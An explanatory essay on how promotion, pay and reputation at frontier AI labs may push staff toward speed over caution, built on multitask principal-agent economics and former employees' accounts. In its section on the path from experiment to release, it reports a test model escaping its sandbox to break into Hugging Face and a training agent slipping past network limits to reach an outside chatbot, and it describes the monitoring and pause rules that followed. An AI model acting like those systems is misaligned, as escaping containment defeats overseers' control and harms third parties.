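# Career incentives inside AI labs and the pressure to put speed before caution

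## What are career incentives in an AI lab, and who sets them?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Like other employers, they steer their staff partly through career incentives, meaning the effects that a person's choices at work have on their pay, rank, reputation or future jobs. These incentives draw more outside attention than in most industries because the product may be dangerous. Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Many observers suspect that the people who build these systems get further in their careers by hurrying than by being careful. Being careful usually takes time, for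 example to run another round of tests or write a memo telling a superior that a model is not ready.

### Who works at a lab

Staff at an AI lab do capabilities work, which aims to make models able to do more, and safety work, which aims to find, measure or reduce the harm models could cause. Researchers do both kinds. Engineers build the systems used to train models and the products customers use. Product managers decide what a product should do and oversee it until launch. Risk evaluators judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use or release. Managers assign work and rate the people who do it.

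The team that launched Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two commercial staff and one product manager, according to *Reflections on OpenAI*, a 2025 account by a former member of the team. That list includes no risk evaluator, although the same writer reported that many people at OpenAI worked on safety systems, mostly against practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm or help with bioweapons.

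These companies have also grown fast. OpenAI went from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year the writer worked there, and Anthropic now employs more than 5,000. Much of the recent hiring is commercial. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted sales and related jobs as 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions and 28 percent of OpenAI's, compared with 12 and 7 percent for research. Postings show whom a company wants to hire, which may differ a good deal from who already works there. A company of thousands can't rely on shared conviction as much as a small group of founders can, so it has to rely more on what it rewards. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it expanded. A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its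 vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

### From experiment to release

A model starts as a collection of small experiments. A researcher changes the learning algorithm or the mix of training data, studies the result and, if it looks promising, tries to get the change into a bigger training run. The largest runs resemble heavy engineering, with strange faults to trace and fix, but researchers have wide discretion at the start of the process. *Reflections on OpenAI* reports a colleague's advice to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive", and adds that researchers probably won't work on a problem considered boring or solved. A dull but useful safety check could also go undone unless a manager assigns it.

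During training, one person's choice can stop the work or let it continue. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI tightened its rules in August. Its most serious automatic alarms now page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Stopping a task could still depend on staff after that change. On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the task ran for about another two and a half hours before staff stopped it, the Japanese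 news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). By November, according to the same report, OpenAI had set its systems to stop the work automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and had built a control system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For other kinds of alarms, the August rules leave the decision to pause with the teams that are paged.

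Testing also leaves room for less visible judgements. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first general release of a new frontier model outside the company. They may skip it for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible body inside Google judges the remaining risk acceptable. For later versions, staff decide whether the model has changed enough to need another assessment. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Evaluators must decide how hard to push a model in a test and how to interpret a borderline score. Under time pressure, they can choose the faster answer to each of these questions without breaking any rule.

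The release decision is the choice of whether and when to put a model into use, inside the company or outside it. Internal release is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can access the company's source code and internal messages well before the public hears of it.

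The three companies make the final decision differently. At OpenAI, an internal panel of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. The committee can also hold back a release until its safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). At Anthropic, staff experts draft a periodic report on the risks of the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and deployment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies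 heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At Google, a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the person who knows the test results best usually advises an executive, who decides whether to launch. Career incentives can lead the evaluator to soften an unwelcome finding, or the executive to launch despite a blunt report of one.

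Evaluators' career incentives also depend on whom they report to. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and spread the work across existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Both sides agree that senior staff now own separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A manager who runs safety work needs good evaluations, whereas an evaluator's manager on a product team may need a launch.

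### Four kinds of reward

Promotion is the most familiar reward, and managers control it. For *Inside OpenAI*, Ojstersek (2026) interviewed the head of engineering for ChatGPT, who described a system with no fixed promotion cycle. Managers compare notes on employees in small meetings through the year, can promote someone at any time, and sometimes cancel formal reviews as superfluous. Google has traditionally scheduled its reviews, though an older report by Krouse and Efrati describes it cutting them from two a year to one and making promotion easier. Managers in an informal system can recognise good work quickly, including a well-judged warning. But such a system also leaves fewer written records, so an employee who suspects they were denied a promotion because of a warning will find it hard to prove.

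AI labs pay employees in cash and in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. Granted equity becomes the employee's own on a set schedule, a process called vesting. Employees of a private company can turn shares into cash through an arranged sale called a tender offer. Executives and the board generally set the size of grants and the timing of these sales, and a manager's rating can raise or lower an individual's grant. Investors outside the company set the share price, so every employee who holds shares, including those who evaluate risk, has some interest in how the market receives the next release.

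Control over authorship and public reputation is split. The employer decides whether a result may be published and whose names go on it, but other researchers judge its worth, and rival labs decide whether to make an offer because of it. Rival labs have mattered a great deal because demand for leading researchers has far exceeded supply. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was holding some departing researchers to clauses that barred them from joining a competitor for six to twelve months. Unpublished work does little for a researcher's reputation. *Reflections on OpenAI* says that most of the company's safety work went unpublished and that the company should release more, so at least in 2025 it may have been harder to build a reputation by being careful.

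Another reward is internal standing, which determines whose ideas get a hearing, who can recruit colleagues to a project and, most importantly, who gets computing power. Research leads and executives allocate that computing power. The same writer observed that at OpenAI nearly every other cost was a "rounding error" beside the price of the processors, and that teams formed quickly around any prototype that showed promise. A researcher with a large allocation can try more ideas, and so has more chances to earn the other three rewards. Safety measures draw on the same supply. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. But scarcity need not always work against caution. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems in August 2026, it gave priority to safety and alignment projects.

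### Companies that race and people who hurry

Most public argument about haste in AI concerns competition between companies. The argument is that a lab that slows down only hands the lead to a rival who may be less careful. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to hold its models to a fixed level of safety regardless of what others do. It says that if one developer paused and the rest went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this idea mathematically. Labs compete for a commercial prize that favours early arrival, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stood to gain. In the baseline case, removing the competition closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between labs that race and labs that coordinate. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.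 If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the low end of the paper's range, the figure falls to 69 percent, or to 44 percent when averaged over the different orders in which the causes can be removed.

There are no employees in that account. Each lab acts as a single mind, with no promotions to win and no manager to please.

The claim about individuals is that an employer rewards the person who ships early more than the person who finds a reason to wait. This could be true at a company with no competitors, and false at a company in a desperate race if it paid its evaluators well for stopping bad launches. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal paper, similarly describes managers' incentives as likely to favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. A product manager interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) said promotions and rewards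 are "very tied to shipping stuff", though that study looked at product managers who work with generative AI, not at frontier labs in particular.

Experiments can blur claims about a company's incentives with claims about its employees' incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race often chose the unsafe way of developing AI, which was faster and paid better, even in the condition with the highest private risk. Each participant was in effect both the company and the employee. The finding is good evidence that people will take risks when speed pays them directly, but a salaried evaluator at a lab may feel that incentive much more weakly, or only through a manager's opinion.

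Competition and individual rewards are probably connected. Executives who fear a rival have good reason to reward speed, and those rewards then push even employees who never think about market share to work faster. The remedies still differ, because easing competition would take a common rule for all labs, whereas a single lab could change its review criteria immediately. Labs can also slow down without waiting for a common rule. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Its announcement covered safeguards and computing, but not how the delay would affect the careers of the people whose projects were halted.

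### What would count as evidence

The claim to test is that career incentives at frontier labs lead employees to choose speed over caution more often than they would if their company faced the same competitors but rewarded them differently.

Written review criteria would be the most direct evidence on the claim that career incentives in AI labs put speed before caution. A promotion standard that counts launches and benchmark scores but ignores prevented harm would support the claim, and a record of evaluators who were promoted after blocking a release would count against it. A bonus for meeting a launch date encourages haste, while deferring bonuses for years and taking them back if the work causes harm should encourage care. A single dismissal or promotion proves very little, so a useful study would follow people who asked for delay, and similar colleagues who did not, for several years.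 The best evidence would come from a lab that changed its rewards while its competitors and staff stayed much the same. If evaluators then reported more problems, or more launches were delayed for safety reasons, the old rewards had been discouraging caution. If neither happened, the claim would be weaker.

The Codex launch shows why such comparisons are needed. *Reflections on OpenAI* recounts how the team built the product in seven weeks. Its author came back early from paternity leave, worked until 11 or midnight most nights and gave up most weekends. He mentions pressure to get a coding agent out, and he clearly loved the work, but he doesn't mention a promotion. People like him might hurry under almost any system of rewards, and labs may well attract a lot of them.

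OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long documents about how they evaluate their models but very little about how they decide whom to promote, so much of the available evidence comes from former employees, interviews with managers and leaks to the press. Some people cannot speak freely because they have signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. Anthropic has committed not to use such agreements in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. People who do speak often have a stake in the matter. Someone who resigned in protest has a reason to defend that decision, and a head of engineering who gives interviews is usually also trying to hire. Their accounts deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's own interest, or when people at different labs independently describe the same thing.

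## Why might rewarding visible progress crowd out caution?

An AI lab wants its researchers to build better models and to take care over what those models might do, but improvements are much easier to see than caution. A benchmark score rises or a product ships, whereas careful work often results in a model that behaves as expected, which attracts no attention. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991), a standard economic analysis of jobs like this, argues that many employers pay a flat wage, even when they can measure output well, because rewarding the measurable part of a job draws workers away from the rest of it.

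Their leading example was a dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model both sides can be right, because teachers may work harder in total and still put less effort into what isn't tested.

### A job with two tasks

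Suppose a researcher divides effort between progress (a1) and caution (a2). Progress might mean getting a new training method to work, while caution might mean running one more test or writing up a result that will annoy people.

The employer can't observe effort directly, so it relies on signals. The signal of progress is x1 = a1 + e1 and the signal of caution is x2 = a2 + e2, where the a terms are effort and the e terms are noise, such as luck, help from colleagues or measurement error. A benchmark score is a fairly good signal that someone has improved a model. A count of reported safety problems is a poor signal of care, because a low count could come from a careful team or from one that hardly looked.

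Pay is a fixed salary plus β for each unit of x1 and γ for each unit of x2. "Pay" can stand for anything employees want from an employer, including promotion or computing power. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), explains a reason to use constant rates. A salesperson on a monthly target may hold back sales once the month's bonus is safe, while a constant rate gives the same incentive to sell at every point. Promotions look more like the monthly target, so people may hurry most in the weeks before a review.

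Noise matters because most people dislike risk to their income. In the model, a reward of γ on a signal with variance σ² costs the employee ½rγ²σ², where r measures dislike of risk, and the employer must offset this with a higher salary. A sensible employer will therefore use strong rewards only where it can measure well. If it has no usable measure of caution, it sets γ for caution at zero.

The last part of the model is the burden of effort. Two tasks compete when more effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, as happens when both draw on the same working day. A researcher adds effort to each task until the burden of one more unit equals its return. If the employer raises β, the researcher does more on progress, which makes each unit of caution more burdensome. The return on caution hasn't changed, so the researcher does less of it.

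Rewarding visible progress can crowd out caution even when workers are not selfish. Holmström and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it, and that people enjoy their work up to some limit.

### A worked example

Let a lab pay β per unit of progress and nothing for caution. The researcher's own concern for safety makes each unit of caution worth 1, in the same units as pay. The cost of effort is ½a1² + ½a2² + ½a1a2, and the final term makes the tasks compete. The researcher chooses a1 and a2 to maximise

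βa1 + a2 − ½a1² − ½a2² − ½a1a2.

Setting the value of one more unit of each kind of effort equal to its cost gives two equations:

β = a1 + ½a2

1 = a2 + ½a1

Their solution is a1 = (4β − 2)/3 and a2 = (4 − 2β)/3.

| Reward for progress (β) | Effort on progress (a1) | Effort on caution (a2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

When β goes from 1 to 1.5, progress doubles and caution halves, although the researcher cares about safety as much as before. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so a manager would see someone working harder.

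The numbers are invented, and the direction of the result depends on the term that makes the tasks compete. Without that term, the researcher chooses a2 = 1 whatever the lab pays for progress. With its sign reversed, so that work on progress makes caution easier, the same rise in β lifts caution from 2 to 2.33. Some lab work may be like that, since an engineer who understands a model well enough to improve it may also find its faults sooner, and customers want products that behave reliably. The tasks are most likely to compete close to a deadline, when running another test takes time away from getting the model ready.

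A lab could keep the reward for progress, β, at 1.5 and restore caution to 0.67 by paying a reward for caution of γ = 0.25. Progress would fall only from 1.33 to 1.17. But if r is 1 and the signal of caution has a variance of 16, that reward would add 0.5 to the salary bill. The lab could instead cut β back to 1, which doesn't require measuring caution. Hiring could also help, since a researcher whose concern for safety was 1.25 would choose 0.67 units of caution even with β at 1.5.

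### Why would an employer allow it?

An employer who understood the problem would limit β. Suppose a unit of progress is worth 2 to the company, which can measure progress exactly. Under Holmström and Milgrom's formula, the best β is then 2 minus half of what a unit of caution is worth to the company. A company that values a unit of caution at 2 would set β at 1, while one that values it at 1 would set β at 1.5 and get half as much caution.

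In their most extreme result, a homeowner hires a builder and can check whether the job finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If punctuality and attention to detail draw on the same pool of effort, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all of that effort into finishing on time. The best contract is a flat fee, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, because the builder still does as much work as is pleasant and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks.

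Contracts in ordinary industries fit this reasoning fairly well. Holmström and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Franchisees also own the long-term value of their restaurants, so they have a reason not to run them down. Electronics companies tended to use their own salaried sales staff where they found individual performance hard to measure. Both examples suggest that employers weaken performance incentives when they value something they can't measure, though neither involves safety.

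The argument about AI labs therefore needs a reason why a lab would keep β too high. The lab may value caution less than the public does. A company can't lose more than it owns, so in purely financial terms a catastrophe that kills many outsiders costs its owners no more than bankruptcy. A lab might also get its rewards wrong. Holmström gives the example of BP, which encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive before the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He thinks this was probably one cause among many. Managers could easily see a successful exploration, while a slightly late repair to a backup system seemed to carry almost no risk.

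Superiors at the bank Wells Fargo checked branch managers' sales daily, and managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. The managers were faking the measure, which is a little different from neglecting another task. The nearest equivalent at a lab would be tuning a model to a benchmark without making it more useful. The case is famous because it ended badly, so it gives little evidence of how many companies offer equally strong rewards without a scandal.

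Employers can also split the job between workers. Holmström and Milgrom show that employers benefit from giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak rewards. A separate team of risk evaluators follows the same logic. A lab can't split the work completely, because the people who train a model make small decisions about caution as they go, such as whether to look into an odd result or carry on.

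### Working for the next employer

A lab doesn't need to offer a commission per benchmark point for β to be high. Most employees are on fixed pay, as Holmström notes, but they also work for promotions and job offers they hope to get later. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) models this motive, which economists call career concerns. A manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody knows the manager's talent, including the manager, so employers estimate it from past output and set wages accordingly. This gives managers a reason to work harder so that they look more talented. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, so it doesn't mislead them, but a manager who eased off would look less able, a situation Holmström compares to a rat race.

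The pressure is normally strongest early in a career. If employers are as unsure about a newcomer's talent as about how much luck affected one year's output, the first year's output makes up half of their new estimate of that talent, the second year's a third of the next estimate, and the third year's a quarter. The incentive eventually fades away if talent never changes, but settles at a steady level if talent drifts over time. That level is higher where talent is less stable or output is easier to observe. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

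This model has only one kind of effort, but Holmström connects it to the multitask problem in his lecture. He argues that career incentives can be unbalanced because some indicators of performance are more visible than others, and that they distort effort much as bonuses do. In the worked example, β can stand for what a unit of visible progress adds to a researcher's prospects. A lab only partly controls β. If rival labs judge candidates by the models they helped to ship, part of β remains even where the current employer pays everyone the same. Races for scientific priority, where the audience is other researchers, also add to β.

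Concern for reputation can also make people timid. Holmström considers a manager whose talent is judged by how their chosen investments turn out. On average, investing leaves the manager's reputation no better than before, so a manager who dislikes risk gains nothing by going ahead and may claim that no worthwhile project came up. In a second example, the manager can't prove how promising a project is, and even a manager who is indifferent to risk ends up investing in nothing.

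A lab employee who expected personal blame for a bad launch might hold back to protect their career. In Holmström's analysis, managers prefer projects where outside causes could explain a failure. An executive who launches a model with a panel's approval and favourable reports from several teams can similarly point to others if it goes badly. Career concerns probably favour haste when one person gets the credit for a launch and many people share the blame for any harm.

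### Visible delays and unseen harms

An evaluator who suspects a fault in a model might ask for two more weeks to fix it. If the fault has a 1 in 50 chance of causing serious harm when left alone, the delay is worthwhile as long as that harm would be more than 50 times as bad as the delay. In 49 of every 50 such cases, nothing would have gone wrong without the fix, and in the other, the fix prevents the harm. An evaluator who is right to ask for time on every occasion will therefore build up a record of delays with no visible benefit.

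Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe how this kind of neglect takes hold even among sensible managers. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, oil, chemicals and semiconductors. A team that falls behind its target can either work longer hours or improve the way it works. Longer hours raise output immediately, while improvements take months in a simple process and can take years in product development. Once people have no spare hours, they start to skip maintenance and documentation.

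Skipping maintenance raises output at first, because machines take time to wear out. Repenning and Sterman call this interval a "grace period". When the machines start to break down, the team falls further behind and has even less time for maintenance. A manager at an electronics plant told them that supervisors spent all their time keeping the line running, so they never found out why it kept producing faulty parts.

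A lab can fall into the same habit if it skips a test, releases the model on time and takes the following weeks without problems as evidence that the test was unnecessary. Problems could take much longer to appear than they do in a factory. A factory that neglects its machines suffers the breakdowns itself, so it has some chance to learn from them. The harm from a model may fall on outsiders, appear after the responsible employee has changed jobs, or depend on a rare combination of circumstances that doesn't arise for years.

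Some kinds of caution are easy to see, however. An evaluator who shows a model escaping from its test environment has a striking result to present. Incidents also change what people notice, as OpenAI's stricter alarm rules after the Hugging Face break-in suggest. People who argue for waiting without a dramatic finding are the most likely to go unrewarded, because they will have little to point to afterwards.

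### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

A company can take a risk that almost everyone who works there would refuse to take alone, because each employee controls only part of the decision. Suppose ten teams each approve their part of a release, and each has a 1 percent chance of having missed something serious. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one team has missed something is nearly 10 percent, which is a larger risk than anyone at the company agreed to.

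Objecting alone may not achieve much. If an engineer refuses to work on a release, the lab can find a replacement, probably someone slightly less suited to the work, and lose a few days, while the engineer may lose their job. A hundred engineers who refused together could stop the release, but each would have to trust the others to follow through. Lab employees do sometimes act together. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 of them signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow AI development, though signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is a much smaller step than refusing an assignment.

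Secrecy and hiring can make the problem worse, even if no executive wants them to. Security rules may stop one team from learning that another rushed its tests. The people who worry most about AI may never apply to a lab, and those who do join may leave if they feel ignored.

Dividing a decision among several people can also protect against recklessness. If any one of ten people can stop a release, it takes only one careful person to stop it. The danger arises when they can only contribute or advise, as is usually the case for evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument also applies less well to the executives who make the final decision, because they control much more of it. If those executives hurry, they may be responding more to other companies than to their own career incentives.

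### Competition between companies

The main alternative explanation is that labs hurry because their rivals do. The money involved makes this plausible. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and needed steadily better models to justify them. She cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. To profit from that investment, the labs have to outpace their competitors.

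On this view, the pressure starts with executives, who fear losing customers, set an early release date and give the evaluators whatever time is left. An evaluator with a guaranteed salary and no interest in promotion would face the same deadline. Rewards inside the company might still favour speed, but changing them would make little difference to when models come out.

Some of what executives say fits this explanation. In September 2026, the chief executives of several frontier labs called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. People who want to slow down but fear doing so alone have good reason to ask for a slowdown that covers everyone. But such a call is easy to make and good publicity, so it isn't strong evidence of what they would accept in practice.

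### The belief that one's own lab must lead

Staff may also hurry because they think they are doing good. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) makes this argument about Anthropic. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company as a researcher in October 2024 and later led a team that built its internal research infrastructure. He left about three months before publishing the letter in late November, and he updated it on 1 December.

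Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects altruistic people, but he sees their altruism as part of the problem. Someone who thinks Anthropic will handle powerful AI better than its rivals has "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead", and can then justify compromises on safety that keep it there. He says the bar for any decision that risked falling behind seemed very high. By his account, the company at first wasn't sure it should do capabilities work at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

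Zarkesh also thinks people at Anthropic have a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors, because the better a rival lab looks, the weaker the case for racing it. People who see themselves as altruists also find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh includes himself in this criticism and writes that he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

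Zarkesh's letter is somewhat more credible because he admits to a fault of his own and credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. Those decisions also count against a simple version of his argument, since a company that always put its lead first wouldn't have made them. But he is one person explaining his own resignation, and he can't observe his colleagues' motives directly. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

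The worked example shows why belief and career incentives are hard to tell apart. A researcher might earn β = 1 and also believe that each unit of progress does 0.5 units of good by keeping a responsible lab in front. The two motives add up to 1.5, so the researcher chooses 1.33 units of progress and 0.33 of caution. The researcher would make the same choices if the lab had raised the reward to 1.5, so someone who saw only the work couldn't tell whether belief or a higher reward was behind it.

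### What each explanation predicts

If career incentives reduce caution, we would expect people at the same lab to behave differently when they face different rewards. An evaluator whose promotion depends on a product manager would let through more borderline results than an equally worried colleague who reports to the head of safety. Newcomers would hurry more than people with established reputations. Under pressure, staff would keep up the checks that managers can count but do less of the open-ended probing that nobody records. They would also ask for more testing time in an anonymous survey than in meetings.

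Competition between companies would affect everyone at a lab more or less together, including people with nothing to gain personally. Testing periods would shorten when a rival announces a strong model and lengthen when the lab has a comfortable lead. Launch dates would hardly move if the lab rewrote its promotion criteria, but they would move if all the labs came under a common rule that they trusted one another to follow.

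On the belief explanation, by contrast, a lab that hurries only because of its rivals should welcome a fair and enforceable slowdown. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic would struggle to accept one, though, because its staff distrust the other labs and could find a reasonable objection to almost any scheme. If belief is the cause, the most convinced employees should hurry the most, even those who have sold their shares and want no promotion. They should give the same answers in private as in public, and slow down if someone persuades them that a rival is careful.

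A little evidence on what staff think in private comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current employees of AI companies. He told Mills that the companies are in a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about whether to stop. Such doubt fits career incentives or competition between companies better than it fits settled conviction. However, employees who invite a well-known critic to speak may be more doubtful than most.

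Zarkesh's change of mind doesn't settle the question either, because when he left Anthropic he lost his like-minded colleagues and his prospects of promotion at once. People who move from one lab to another would be more informative. Someone who hurried at Anthropic because they believed Anthropic must lead should have less reason to hurry after moving to OpenAI, while someone who hurried to advance their career should carry on much as before if OpenAI rewards the same things.

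## What do AI labs promote and praise people for?

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had earlier founded a software company, worked at OpenAI for about a year and published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, three weeks after leaving. He wrote that the company had historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. He added that many very capable leaders weren't much good at presenting to the whole company or at office politics, and he thought these skills mattered less at OpenAI than they might elsewhere.

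It isn't obvious how a cautious person would fare under a standard that rewards having good ideas and executing them. Someone who thinks of a better way to monitor a model and builds it meets that standard, but a person who reads the test results and argues for waiting a month has built nothing, even if the argument is right.

### Building things at OpenAI

French-Owen describes a strong "bias to action". Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of the coding agent Codex circulated before the company decided to launch one. The team that planned to do the work usually made the technical decisions, which he sums up as "code wins". An engineer with this freedom could also build a safety tool that no manager had asked for, but people who object to a project without building an alternative probably have less influence.

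Maintenance seems to have suffered. He found about half a dozen libraries that did much the same jobs, the main server code had become "a bit of a dumping ground", and the automatic checks on shared code broke often. He blames rapid growth and a lack of tools for these problems, and credits OpenAI's internal teams with working hard on them. One would also expect such problems at a company where people get more credit for building than for maintaining, but a company that triples in size within a year might have them however it rewarded people.

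The Codex launch gives some idea of what earned help and admiration. When the team needed more people to meet its launch date, the managers of ChatGPT lent it two experienced engineers the next day. The night before the announcement, five people stayed up until four in the morning to get the software running. French-Owen calls the launch one of the highlights of his career and reports that Codex produced 630,000 public code changes in its first 53 days, or about 78,000 for each engineer on the team. A colleague who had spent those weeks looking for ways to misuse Codex would have struggled to find a comparable figure for that work.

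He also defended the company, where he thought safety was "more of a thing" than its critics suppose. Many people there worked on practical dangers. He knew of some who worked on theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power, but he didn't think these were the focus. He wrote that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing, and that the high stakes made OpenAI more serious than outsiders might expect.

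French-Owen left OpenAI on good terms and said the quality of the work might draw him back, so his praise of his colleagues' motives calls for some care. His goodwill makes his remarks on promotion more believable, because he meant them as a compliment and had no grievance. He was less sure they would stay true, noting in a footnote that OpenAI had begun to hire many senior leaders from outside. Those leaders made their reputations under another employer's rules.

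### Advice from people who train models

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, published advice on running training teams in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a post on the site Interconnects. He drew partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs. The advice is about how to produce strong models. It shows which behaviour these leaders value, but it doesn't set out anyone's promotion criteria.

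Lambert wants decisions to depend mainly on results. He warns managers against forcing a colleague's work into the final model just so the colleague can claim a contribution, and against letting teams push their way into an important project. He thinks the whole system will crumble if senior directors hold back a release until it includes their own teams' results. The desire for credit can therefore slow a launch as well as speed it up.

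Some of his other advice would suit a careful person. He tells managers to expect failed training runs and not to overreact to them, which should make it easier to report bad news. He also thinks that much of the most useful work, especially on data, is unglamorous, and that focusing on a single test score holds back progress elsewhere.

None of Lambert's recommendations deals with safety. He writes that a training team needs "extreme isolation from other company goals" to concentrate on one model. If safety testing is one of those goals, a well-run training team would leave it to others. That may be a sensible division of labour, but the people with the most influence over a model would then earn their standing from its performance.

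### Launches and maintenance at Google

Former Google engineers made a similar complaint before the current generation of AI models existed. Michael Lynch wrote in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018) that managers could not promote their direct reports or even vote on their promotion. A small committee of senior engineers and managers who had never heard of the candidate made the decision. They relied on a "promo packet" of recommendations from teammates, design documents and short essays by the candidate explaining why their work deserved promotion.

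Lynch spent four years at the company and came to judge his tasks by how they would look to the committee. Fixing bugs, helping colleagues and writing good code did little for him. Part of his difficulty was that he had worked on a data pipeline that recorded few metrics, so he had little to show strangers for his work, according to a passage quoted in *Working at Google* (2018). ITPro's *Ex-Google engineer slams company as 'arrogant' and lacking innovation* reports that Steve Yegge, another former engineer, said Google rewarded successful launches of new features and products, and that staff copied rivals to achieve them.

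A risk evaluator who had kept a test suite working for two years would have had as little to show the committee as Lynch did. But the committee did give cautious staff one advantage, because a manager who resented a warning couldn't simply refuse the promotion. A manager might be able to do that under the informal system that the head of engineering for ChatGPT has described.

Google later moved to a single yearly review, Krouse and Efrati reported. The change gave employees fewer deadlines to rush to meet, but it would not in itself make maintenance carry more weight in reviews. A company can change the criteria directly, as Microsoft did when it added security to its employees' reviews.

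Rewarding employees for launching things does not guarantee that an organisation launches them quickly. Mollman (2023) reported in *Former Googler pulls back the curtain on a bureaucratic 'maze'* that Praveen Seshadri, a former Google software engineer, called Google a "once-great company" that had "slowly ceased to function" in a bureaucratic maze. Lynch and Seshadri may both be right. If each employee needs a launch of their own, the company can fill up with competing projects and move slowly as a whole. The two may also have worked in different parts of a very large company.

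### The Gemini model that never came out

Google's Gemini models briefly led the field in November 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI overtook them. In April 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged Google DeepMind to move faster in a talk to hundreds of employees, according to a person familiar with the remarks cited in *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Business Times. In May, Google promised its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but never released it. Google missed three deadlines for the model, including the June date and one in mid-July, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

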